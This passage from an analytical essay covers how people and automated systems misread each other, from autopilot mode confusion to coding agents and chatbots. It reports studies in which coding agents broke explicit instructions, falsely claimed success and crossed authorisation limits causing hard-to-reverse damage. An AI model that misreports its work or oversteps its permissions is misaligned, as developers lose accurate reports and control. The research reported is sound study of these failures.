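2. For each item, write down what the user will see and hear at that moment, what else will demand attention, and how long the user has to respond.
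3. Take the items with no signal, or with a signal that users could easily miss, and test them with users doing realistic work.

For the autopilot in the simulator, the list might begin like this:

| Automatic change | Signal to the pilot | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs near maximum speed | Vertical speed appears in red | The aircraft is level |
| Disconnects above maximum speed | Autopilot indicator disappears, but the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm | The autopilot will stop the climb |
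| Levels off when speed protection contradicts the target altitude | A notice on the main flight display | The autopilot has failed |

The last row would be easy to overlook because it comes from a combination of rules. Ten automatic changes form 45 pairs, few enough for a team to review at a desk after crossing out those that can't occur together. The team should also look for pairs of signals that block each other, as the two alarms did.

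FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the American aviation regulator, helps with the second step. It requires an automated system to keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Someone other than the designer should judge whether the display does this. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of such breakdowns, some replied that the system was logical to them and that other people didn't understand it. The reviewer also has to allow for a busy user. Woods and Sarter point out that dealing with an automated system tends to take the most work when the situation is already most demanding, so a signal that is obvious on a quiet screen may be useless during an emergency. The check also assumes that the machine reports its own state accurately, which is not true of coding agents that wrongly report success.

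When testing, the team should record separately whether users notice a change, whether they can explain it, and whether they handle it in time. A single score would have hidden the differences between the three situations in the simulator. The team should recruit users with different amounts of experience, not only beginners. In Olson's account of the approval study, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have the experience to make up for it.

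A small test can reveal a problem more easily than it can rule one out. If one user in five would miss a change, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten testers will miss it. But if all ten notice it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If thirty testers all notice it, the upper limit is still almost 10 per cent. If a miss could be catastrophic, the team should make the change safe even for a user who never notices it.

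Pizziol and colleagues suggest three responses when a test confirms a problem: change the rule, improve the feedback, or train the users repeatedly. Changing the rule is the most effective because it can remove the misreading altogether, but it isn't always possible. For example, an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the range of speeds the autopilot can handle. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* reports a proposal that the pilot should have to acknowledge a disconnection before it happens. This would help when the autopilot approaches its limits gradually, but a sudden gust may leave no time to wait for the pilot. Training alone looks weak, because the pilots in the simulator missed the climb soon after they were trained.

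### Showing state, reason and next action

Better feedback could tell users what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the unexpected level-off, Pizziol and colleagues suggest a message explaining that the speed is too high and that the vertical speed contradicts the target. Their experiment did not test such a message, so it provides no evidence that the message would help.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, published up to January 2021, that compared displays revealing more or less about an automated system. The overall trend was favourable. In several experiments, people who saw the reasons behind a machine's proposal, or its expected results, were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Operators of drones understood the situation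 better when the display showed the aircraft's past, present and projected flight paths.

In most studies that reported workload, the added information did not increase it. Two experiments did find an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and in the other, participants reported more physical effort, which the experimenters attributed to reading the extra text. The remaining studies found no difference or a reduction. For example, people found their own work less demanding when an automated wingman, an aircraft flying in formation with theirs, told them how it planned to support them.

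Three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, by Skraaning and Jamieson, show how much the result can depend on the details. When the display showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, operators responded faster to faults and found the task less complex. Spoken messages naming the failed equipment did not improve their awareness of the situation, but messages that also gave the reason did. In the last experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. The operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer process deviations and verified less information. The extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, but the automation had also changed, so the experiments can't separate the two causes.

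Other displays made no difference, perhaps because they showed people what they already knew. In one experiment, a robot reported an obstacle and the direction of its own turn. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve people's awareness, and most of them could presumably have guessed the reason. A forecast of the machine's next action is more likely to help when that action is hard to infer, as when an autopilot is about to climb even though the pilot has commanded level flight.

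How researchers measure awareness also affects the results. One study found an improvement on a test of what participants knew about the situation, but not in their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. A team that asks users whether a new display keeps them well informed may therefore learn little about whether those users would notice a silent change.

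The evidence has other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task, and more than half concerned military operations. All 17 added information cumulatively, typically the machine's current state first, then its reasons, then its forecast. As a result, few can show whether the forecast would have worked without the reasons, which matters to a designer who has room for only one short line. The surest way to choose that line is to test each version of the display with the same silent change and compare how many users notice it, explain it and respond in time.

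## Finding what the machine will misread in people

People have to work out what a machine is doing, and the machine in turn has to work out what people mean. An instruction, a correction or an override is ambiguous evidence of that. Suppose a hospital program recommends 10 milligrams of a painkiller and the doctor orders 5. The program records only that the doctor halved the dose, but there are at least four possible reasons:

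| Why the doctor changed the dose | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The program miscalculated | Someone corrects the calculation |
| The doctor puts the patient's alertness ahead of quick relief | The program lets doctors set that priority |
| The patient mentioned a bad reaction that is missing from the record | Someone adds it to the record |
| The doctor misread the screen | The program shows the dose again and learns nothing |

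A program that treats every override as its own error will lower its doses in all four cases. If only 40 of 100 overrides corrected real errors, it will also lower its doses in response to the other 60, and some of its later recommendations will be too low. Doctors will then override those as well. But a program that ignores overrides will keep making the original 40 errors.

The comparisons that locate a disagreement can also help separate these causes. For example, if the program recommends 5 milligrams once it has the missing fact, the problem was missing information. If the doctor accepts 10 when she sees the same case again, she probably slipped the first time. A hospital can't investigate every override this way, but it could examine a random sample before letting a program learn from the rest.

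### When the true reason is not on the list

A machine that learns from corrections can only choose among the reasons its designers gave it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, examined what happens when a person's real reason is not among them. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee, and a person can push the arm while it moves. The robot scores each possible path by features, such as height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. After a push, a standard learning rule changes the weight as follows:

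new weight = old weight − α × (feature value after the push − feature value before it)

where α sets the speed of learning. A higher weight makes height more costly, so the arm stays lower.

Suppose height is the only feature, and a person twists the arm to keep the mug upright but also happens to lower it by 5 centimetres. If α is 4 per metre, the weight rises by 0.2 and the robot plans a lower path. The mug still tilts, because nothing in the robot's scoring represents tilt. The person corrects it again but raises the arm by 5 centimetres this time, so the weight drops by 0.2. In a similar example from Bobu and colleagues, the person's corrections taught the arm false weights and it began to oscillate, which made the robot worse without bringing it any closer to what she wanted.

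Keeping a probability for each possible reason does not solve the problem. The probabilities have to add up to one, so evidence against one listed reason counts in favour of the others, even if all of them are wrong. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well its features can explain the push at all:

confidence = k / (2λ × (u² − v²))

Here u is the strength of the actual push, and v is the strength of the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. The constants are k, the number of dimensions of the push, and λ, which reflects how much people are assumed to avoid effort. If u is 10 and v is 9, the bracket equals 19. If v is only 3, it equals 91, and confidence is about a fifth as high, because a person who wanted only to lower the arm would be unlikely to push so hard in other directions.

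The robot uses this confidence to estimate the probability that its features explain the correction, then scales the learning step by that probability. At a probability of 0.1, the weight in the mug example would change by about 0.02 instead of 0.2. In Bobu and colleagues' examples, this greatly reduced the false learning, and the arm still learned normally when the person did care about height.

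However, low confidence can mean either that the push was clumsy or that the person had a reason missing from the robot's list of features. The robot is right to ignore a clumsy push. If it ignores a push made for a missing reason, it avoids learning the wrong lesson, but the mug will tilt again and the person will have to correct it again. The method can also miss an unlisted reason that resembles a listed one. For example, if someone lowers the arm so that a child can reach the mug, height above the table fully explains the push. Adding features does not necessarily help, because a correction is more likely to match a feature by chance when the list is longer. Bobu and colleagues say that robots need better ways to obtain varied input and to show people what they have learned. When its confidence is low, a robot could at least ask the person the reason for the push.

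### How often assistants ask

In conversation, people deal with ambiguity through grounding, which means establishing that they understand each other. When grounding fails, they use repair, a turn that corrects the misunderstanding. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for grounding and repair in three sets of English-language logs. The first, WildChat, contains conversations between OpenAI models and people who agreed to share their data in return for free access. The second came from Bing Chat, a large commercial service that also used OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant.

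The researchers sorted turns into three classes. Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding, as when a user corrects the assistant, rewords the request or starts again. Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty by clarifying, or by giving more than the other side asked for in the hope of covering what it needs. Advancing acts show that the conversation is on track, for example by acknowledging a request or asking a follow-up question. A language model assigned the labels and scored 0.75 against labels that three of the researchers agreed on, where 1 would be a perfect match.

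| Share of that side's turns | With a language model | With a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords the request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that users clarified three times as often as the language models did, but the people who played assistants clarified just as rarely as the models. The human assistants and the models differed more in how often users had to correct a misunderstanding. The human assistants may have chosen better moments to ask, or their tasks may have been clearer. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult. Asking few questions is therefore a fault only when users have to make up for it with corrections. In WildChat, 10.7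 per cent of sessions by returning users were fresh attempts at something they had tried within the previous half hour.

To test whether models ask questions at the right time, the researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to forecast, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next turn would advance the conversation, disambiguate it or address a misunderstanding. They selected messages for which the forecast was confident and correct. Depending on the category, a model passes by asking a follow-up question, asking for clarification or just answering.

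The models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was. With four categories of roughly equal size, a model that never asked questions would score about 25 per cent, so these models behaved almost as if they could not ask. These results are too old to use for ranking current assistants.

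When the forecaster predicted trouble, the system added an instruction to ask for clarification or to follow up. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54 per cent, which shows that even a small model can ask when told to. But the gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only messages that a similar forecaster had classified correctly. On unselected messages, the forecaster was only modestly better than chance (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

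### Where coding agents go wrong

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands for a developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. It looked for episodes where a developer visibly corrected or objected to what the agent had done.

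A language model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It had to support every episode with quotations, but it sometimes flagged behaviour the developer had not complained about, or faults by the agent that the log could not show. A second pass removed such cases and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes, and the method had found most of the episodes in them.

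| What went wrong | Share of episodes | A frequent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38% | It failed to follow a clear instruction (74%) |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% | The instruction left a gap (44%) |
| The agent misreported its own work, often by claiming success | 23% | The log did not reveal the cause (48%) |

An episode could belong to several categories. In a typical misreading, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Some agents took a question about the code as permission to change it.

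Clarifying questions can address only some of these causes. Tang and colleagues attributed only 15 per cent of all episodes to an underspecified instruction, and another 9 per cent to an agent doing more than the developer had requested, which asking permission might have prevented. Asking does not help when an agent breaks a constraint it was clearly given. A check before the agent finishes would be more useful, such as comparing the changed files with the list of files it was allowed to touch. The labels for causes are among the least reliable in the study. The model matched the experts' final judgment in only 72 per cent of cases, and it could not determine a cause in 27 per cent of episodes.

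Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33 per cent of episodes. In 91.49 per cent of these, the agent made the correction after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent. The log therefore showed an agent making a correction after an objection in about 8.5 per cent of all episodes. In the 90.67 per cent without a visible resolution, the developer may have accepted the next attempt without comment, fixed the code by hand or given up.

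Agents probably also correct themselves more than 3 per cent of the time. The study counted an episode only if the developer objected, so it would usually have left out mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone noticed, and work that the developer undid without comment. A company that wants to know how often its agents misread people should therefore compare the logs with what happened to the code, and ask some developers about sessions where they did not complain.

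Silence can mislead a machine in the same way. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with 22 mental health experts on 21 written conversations between a client and a chatbot in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*. The working relationship had become strained in every conversation, and sometimes the strain looked like cooperation, as when a client gave very short replies or went along with a suggestion without agreeing. The models matched the intended labels more often than the experts did, mainly by picking up explicit wording in single turns. But the experts rated the models' proposed repairs as only moderately effective, partly because the repairs turned to problem-solving too quickly. The conversations were written to contain recognisable signs of strain, so detection was probably easier than it would be in practice. The results still suggest that a system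 may recognise a misunderstanding without being able to repair it.

### Half of all prompts

SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, has since more than tripled in size. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. The paper reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2 per cent of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns.

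Pushback includes reports that the code failed and corrections that supplied new information, so these figures do not show that the agent misunderstood half of what people asked. Tang and colleagues counted only about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, compared with pushback on roughly 46 per cent of prompts in SWE-chat. They required stronger evidence, and one episode can include several objections. Comparing two agents requires using the same definition for both, since the choice here changes the apparent rate about ninefold.

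The sample is also limited to developers who chose to publish their sessions, and 16 per cent of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Developers who abandoned the agent's work entirely may have left no record. A language model labelled the pushback, and Baumann and colleagues advise users of the data to validate such labels before relying on them.

In one of their examples, a user asked the agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. From the interruption alone, an agent could not tell whether the commands were dangerous, whether they were too slow or whether it had the wrong task. Only the repeated request made the last explanation likely.

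### How a wrong assumption survives

Users often correct an assistant by adding the detail it lacked. This works less well than they might expect, because the assistant's earlier guesses remain in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this by dividing complete instructions into pieces. One example is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready, then supplies the facts one at a time.

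If the assistant answers as soon as it knows the production rate and the target, it will assume that nothing melts and give three hours. When the user then mentions that eight snowballs melt each hour, the assistant should recalculate with a net gain of 12 per hour, which gives five hours. But the conversation now includes the assistant's first solution, and a model may build on that solution instead of starting again.

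The experiment covered six kinds of task, 15 language models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the instructions arrived one piece at a time. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best results fell by 16 per cent, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The same request could therefore succeed in one conversation and fail badly in another, depending partly on what the model assumed early on.

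Laban and Hayashi attribute this to several model behaviors. Models attempted complete answers too early and filled gaps with assumptions. They then relied too much on those answers and gave less weight to information from the middle of the conversation. Long replies worsened the problem because they contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements. Two models designed to reason at length before answering did no better.

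Repeating the requirements helped only in part. For GPT-4o, on four of the tasks, the average scores were:

| How the model received the requirements | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 93.0 |
| The pieces together in one list | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating all earlier pieces each turn | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 |

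The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the model had a complete list of requirements when it gave its final answer, but in the last row it also had the earlier conversation. The difference of about 14 points suggests that the earlier turns themselves hurt its performance. If an assistant keeps returning to a wrong assumption, the user may therefore do better to start a new conversation and state everything at once than to correct it again.

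The simulated user was a language model that released at most one fact per turn, which is more gradual than most real requests. A smaller experiment with two models found the same problem when the instruction was split into only two parts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer work suggests that the problem is not a fixed limit of language models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users intend and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports a method that significantly reduced the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closed the gap in five models, although the tests contained only about 100 instructions per task.

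Those results concern requests that start out incomplete. A user who changes her mind creates a harder problem, because the assistant has to discard something that was true when she wrote it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews work by Tack and colleagues in which performance could also fall when users revised their intent. According to the same review, language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once someone points out where it is. "You assumed in your second answer that nothing melts" is therefore probably a better correction than "that's wrong". The vague correction could also lead an assistant that tends to give way under pushback to abandon a correct answer.

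A misreading is especially hard to repair if the assistant presents it as something already agreed. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) describes a coding session in which he postponed merging code into a shared framework. The assistant approved, then listed the later merge among the things to avoid. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none identified the reversal without help. This is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen, since he presents only two cases from his own sessions and judged all the answers himself. But it is a good reason for the user to write the summary that opens a new conversation, or at least to check the assistant's version against the original words.

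### When a question is worth asking

An assistant should ask when the expected cost of the misreading that the question would prevent is greater than the cost of the question:

ask if p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of a misreading, r is the share of that risk that the question would remove, L is the loss if the misreading occurs, and c is the cost of asking. Shaikh and colleagues point to this kind of decision-theoretic reasoning, which Eric Horvitz applied to user interfaces in 1999, as a possible guide for language models.

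Suppose a coding agent has a 20 per cent chance of misreading a request and wasting 30 minutes of the developer's time. The expected loss is 6 minutes. If a one-minute question would prevent the misreading, asking saves 5 minutes on average. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3 per cent. But if the agent would do the same thing whatever the developer replied, the question is worthless, however uncertain the agent is.

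Questions cease to pay as they remove the uncertainty. Suppose each one takes a minute and halves the remaining risk:

| Questions | Remaining risk | Expected waste (minutes) | Time spent on questions (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 3.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.50 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.38 | 4 | 4.38 |

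The second question takes one minute and saves 1.5. The third would also take a minute but save only 0.75, so the agent should stop after two. Putting both questions in a single message might reduce the time they take and make a third worthwhile. If the developer is tired of questions and answers carelessly, r falls and the agent should stop sooner.

Whether an agent should ask a question depends as much on how much a misreading would waste as on how likely it is. Half of Claude Code's turns in SWE-chat last no more than about 20 seconds. If a misreading in such a turn takes two minutes to notice and redo, a one-minute question is worth asking only when the chance of a misreading exceeds 50 per cent, so an agent that rarely asks in short turns may be behaving sensibly. But one turn in a thousand lasts at least 55 minutes, and a wrong assumption at the start can waste nearly an hour. If the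 agent is about to delete a day's uncommitted work (480 minutes), a misreading risk of about 0.2 per cent is enough to justify a one-minute question. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of them an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. In such cases the system should block the action until the developer approves it, because an agent that ignores a limit may also fail to ask.

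A question that takes a developer one minute to answer may hold up an agent for an hour if the developer is at lunch. The agent can often avoid this delay by asking before the developer leaves, or by working on a part of the task that does not depend on the answer.

The probability is the hardest term to estimate. A team can start by counting how often, in its own records, a certain kind of request led to work that had to be redone because of a misunderstanding. It also needs test cases labeled by whether the assistant has enough information to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides 1,661 of these, each a conversation up to a certain user turn. A fixed rule labels the assistant as lacking information until the user has revealed every detail on a list of essentials. Eight people audited the original set and found that some lists included details that only confirmed the obvious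 default. An assistant trained on those labels could have learned to ask unnecessary questions.

An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, for example by saying "I'll add numbered pages, not endless scrolling." The developer can read this in a few seconds and object before the agent has done much work. SWE-chat offers some indirect support for showing a plan first. The step in which the agent finishes its plan and starts carrying it out made up 0.1 per cent of all its actions, but 14.7 per cent of the last actions before an interruption. This may be partly because a finished plan is a natural place to stop, but it also suggests that developers use the plan to catch misreadings while they are still easy to correct. Stating an assumption is not enough when an action would be hard to undo, because the developer may not read it in time.

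## Judging whether a disagreement will fade or grow

Even an assistant that asks good questions will misread some requests, but not every dispute that follows needs anyone to step in. Whether one does depends on what is likely to happen over the next few decisions. A disagreement can return because its cause remains, because the person and the machine are both correcting the same error, or because each resists more when the other resists. Simple arithmetic is often enough to tell which of these explanations are possible.

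### Causes that carry over

Persistence is how much a disagreement raises the probability of another at the next decision. Tang and colleagues measured it between consecutive coding-agent sessions in the same repository. The probability that a session had at least one visible misalignment was 0.519 if the previous session had one and 0.336 if it did not.

Suppose these two probabilities never change and nothing else matters. Every misaligned session follows either a misaligned session or a clean one, so in the long run the share of misaligned sessions, s, must satisfy

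s = 0.519 × s + 0.336 × (1 − s)

This gives s = 0.336 / 0.817, or 41 per cent. A run of misaligned sessions has a probability of 0.481 of ending after each one, so the average run lasts 1 / 0.481, or 2.1 sessions. If sessions were independent and had the same overall rate, the average run would last 1.7. The effect of a misaligned session also fades quickly. The probability of misalignment is 52 per cent in the next session, 43 per cent in the second, and almost back to 41 per cent in the third. Even at face value, these figures describe misalignment that recurs more often than it would by chance, then dies out.

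The same two probabilities can arise with no carry-over at all. Imagine that half the repositories have a fixed misalignment rate of 62 per cent and half have a fixed rate of 20 per cent, and that no session affects the next. A misaligned session is more likely to come from a troubled repository, where the next session is also likely to go wrong:

after a misaligned session: (0.62² + 0.20²) / (0.62 + 0.20) = 0.518

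after a clean session: (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.38 + 0.80) = 0.335

The overall rate is again 41 per cent and the average run again lasts 2.1 sessions, so the published figures don't prove that misalignment compounds.

Differences this large between repositories are quite plausible. If every turn had a 5.1 per cent chance of trouble, as the average for command-line sessions suggests, 19 per cent of 4-turn sessions would go wrong, compared with 61 per cent of 18-turn sessions. How long developers tend to make their sessions could therefore produce nearly the whole mixture. The misalignment rate also fell during the study, which makes neighbouring sessions resemble each other because they took place at about the same time.

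A team can separate the two explanations by looking one session further back. If only the latest session matters, the probability of trouble after a misaligned session is 52 per cent whatever came before it. In the mixture, it is 58 per cent if the previous two sessions were both misaligned and 45 per cent if only the latest one was. The team can also shuffle the sessions within each repository many times and recalculate the two probabilities. Shuffling keeps each repository's overall rate but removes any effect of one session on the next. If the gap between the probabilities remains, the repositories differ, and if it shrinks, the order of sessions matters.

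Tang and colleagues also looked at which problems recurred when two neighbouring sessions both went wrong. Every kind of misalignment was more likely than usual to appear in the second session if it had appeared in the first. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely, and operational errors, such as malformed commands, were 4.1 times as likely. In one of their examples, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's Windows shell did not accept, and corrected this when told. An agent that starts the next session without that information could easily repeat the mistake without either side having reacted to the other. The remedy is to put the rule in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

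Carry-over is more plausible within a single conversation. The experiments by Laban and Hayashi are better evidence of it than any chat log, though the logs that Shaikh and colleagues analysed look more dramatic. In WildChat, the probability that a user would address a misunderstanding was 0.12 on the first turn and 0.30 on a turn that followed another such attempt. In Bing Chat, the corresponding probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32.

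The first turn is a poor baseline, however, because the assistant has not yet replied and the conversation contains nothing to correct. A first message can count as a correction or rewording only if the user is retrying a request from an earlier session. It is fairer to compare the 30 per cent with the rate for all user turns, which was about 23 per cent. If the rate is 30 per cent after an addressing turn and 23 per cent overall, it must be about 21 per cent after other turns. An increase from 21 to 30 per cent is much smaller than one from 12 to 30. This estimate is rough because the 23 per cent is an average over both services and includes first turns. Leaving out first turns would raise the baseline and narrow the gap further.

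Shaikh and colleagues found that success clustered too. In WildChat, the probability of a turn showing that the conversation was on track was 0.32 at the start and 0.47 after another such turn. We would expect both kinds of cluster if some requests are easier than others.

The persistence model applies when something identifiable carries over from one decision to the next, such as a wrong assumption in a conversation or a false lesson a program learned from an override. Removing that assumption or lesson should shorten the runs of disagreement. If projects merely differ in difficulty, starting a fresh session will change little, and it makes more sense to find out what the troubled projects have in common.

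### Two corrections for one error

A disagreement can also grow when person and machine want exactly the same result. Suppose the oil in a tank is 10 centimetres too high, and both the operator and the controller correct it. If each removes a fraction g of the error at every step and makes no allowance for the other, then

next error = (1 − 2g) × current error

If only one side corrects, it multiplies the error by 1 − g. An error dies out only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, so one side correcting alone can eliminate the error with any g between 0 and 2, but when both sides correct, g must be between 0 and 1.

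At g = 1.1, each side overcorrects by 10%. Acting alone, either side would turn an excess of 10 centimetres into a shortfall of 1, then an excess of 0.1. Acting together, they remove 22 centimetres, which leaves the level 12 too low, and then add 26.4, which leaves it 14.4 too high. Because the error grows when both sides act, the pair would fail a test that each side would pass alone.

At g = 0.6, the pair is stable, because the multiplier is −0.2. But suppose both act on readings that are one step old:

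next error = current error − 1.2 × previous error

At first neither side reacts, because the old reading still looks normal. Later, both keep lowering the level after it has fallen too far. The swings grow by about 10 per cent per step (a factor of √1.2).

| Step | One side, g = 1.1 | Both, g = 1.1 | Both, g = 0.6 | Both, g = 0.6, old readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
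| 1 | −1.0 | −12.0 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −17.3 | −0.1 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −24.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 19.1 |

If the two sides remove different fractions, only the sum of those fractions determines whether the disagreement fades. The sum must stay below 2 when readings are current, below 1 when they are one step old, and below about 0.62 when they are two steps old. Adding a second corrector, even a careful one, can therefore destabilise a system that worked well with one, and so can a slower sensor.

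This model applies when both sides detect the same error, both can act on it, and neither reduces its own correction to allow for the other's. It applies to software as well as to physical controls. If a loop in a program stops one item too early, and the developer and the coding agent each add one to the limit, the loop will run one item too far. If both then subtract one, the original error returns. The usual sign of mutual correction is an error that keeps changing direction. The remedy is to let one side correct at a time, make smaller corrections, or wait until the effect of the last correction is visible.

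In pilot-induced oscillation, a well-known related problem, an aircraft's nose swings up and down because the pilot's corrections lag behind its motion. The pilot pulls back when the nose is low, but the nose is already rising by the time the aircraft responds, so the pull adds to the upswing. The pilot then pushes forward, again too late. Despite its name, the oscillation also depends on the aircraft, and the same hand movements might be harmless in one that responded faster.

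The last column of the table would look the same if one pilot, acting alone, removed 1.2 times an old error. An oscillation alone therefore does not show that a person and a machine are fighting, and an investigator has to look at both sets of control inputs. If the pilot's inputs alone account for the swing, switching off the automation may not stop it. Making smaller inputs, or briefly making none, usually helps because it reduces the total correction.

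### Different targets

When the two sides steer towards different targets, the result can look steady while the conflict grows. Suppose a driver wants to travel 40 centimetres left of the lane centre, and the assistance system steers for the centre. If they are equally strong, the car settles midway, 20 centimetres from each target. If each side adds half a newton-metre of torque for every second that this error lasts, the opposing torques cancel, and the car holds its line while both sides push harder.

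After ten seconds, the system reaches its limit of 5 newton-metres, the figure Wang and colleagues used in their simulator. The driver keeps adding torque, and the car starts to move left. If the driver had tired first, the car would have moved towards the centre. If either side had suddenly let go, the other's unopposed torque would have pulled the car sideways.

In the simulation by Varga and colleagues, the two sides' efforts stayed constant because each depended only on the distance to its goal. For effort to grow without limit, at least one side has to respond to how long the error has lasted. Many controllers are designed to do this, since adding up past errors helps them overcome a steady disturbance such as a crosswind. Such a controller responds to a driver who holds a different line much as it would to a crosswind. A log of the car's position alone would not reveal the growing effort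 for ten seconds, so the log has to include the torque.

### Matching that overshoots

Conflict can escalate even when both sides have the same goal and neither wants to win. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor first pressed one participant's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, about the weight of 25 grams. Each person then had to return the force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent per turn, and was 3.2 newtons higher after eight turns.

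To find out why, the researchers tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed each person's left finger, and the person then reproduced the force on the same finger. People pressed too hard when they used their right index finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effect of a person's own movement and subtracts part of it, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* describes the same pattern in later work that used a slider instead of a joystick.

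When a person and a machine take turns pushing on each other, each returns some multiple of the force it just received. The force grows if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If the machine returned exactly the force it received and the person returned 1.38 times as much, the force would grow by 38 per cent per exchange. It would shrink if the machine returned 72 per cent or less of what it received, since 1.38 × 0.72 is just under 1. A designer can choose the machine's multiplier, but can't change how the brain weighs its own movements.

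The experiment involved no machine partner, and the joystick result suggests that people who act through a lever or a button may not overshoot in this way. Typing an objection to a chatbot is even less like the experiment. The findings apply most directly to physical contact, such as when a person and a robot carry a table together. In a quarrel over physical contact, both people could honestly say that the other pushed harder, so an investigator should trust a force recording over a person's account.

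### Retaliation and forgiveness

In reciprocity, each side bases its next move on the other's last move. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other 0.

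A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players cooperate indefinitely as long as neither makes a mistake. But suppose Ann defects by accident. Ben defects in the next round in response, while Ann cooperates because Ben had cooperated. They now take turns defecting. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, a player spends equal time in each of the four possible combinations, and the average payoff is

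(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round

This average is the same for any constant error rate above zero, as long as both players err equally often. Rarer errors only make each phase last longer. If each player errs in 1 per cent of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a short game may end before the problem appears.

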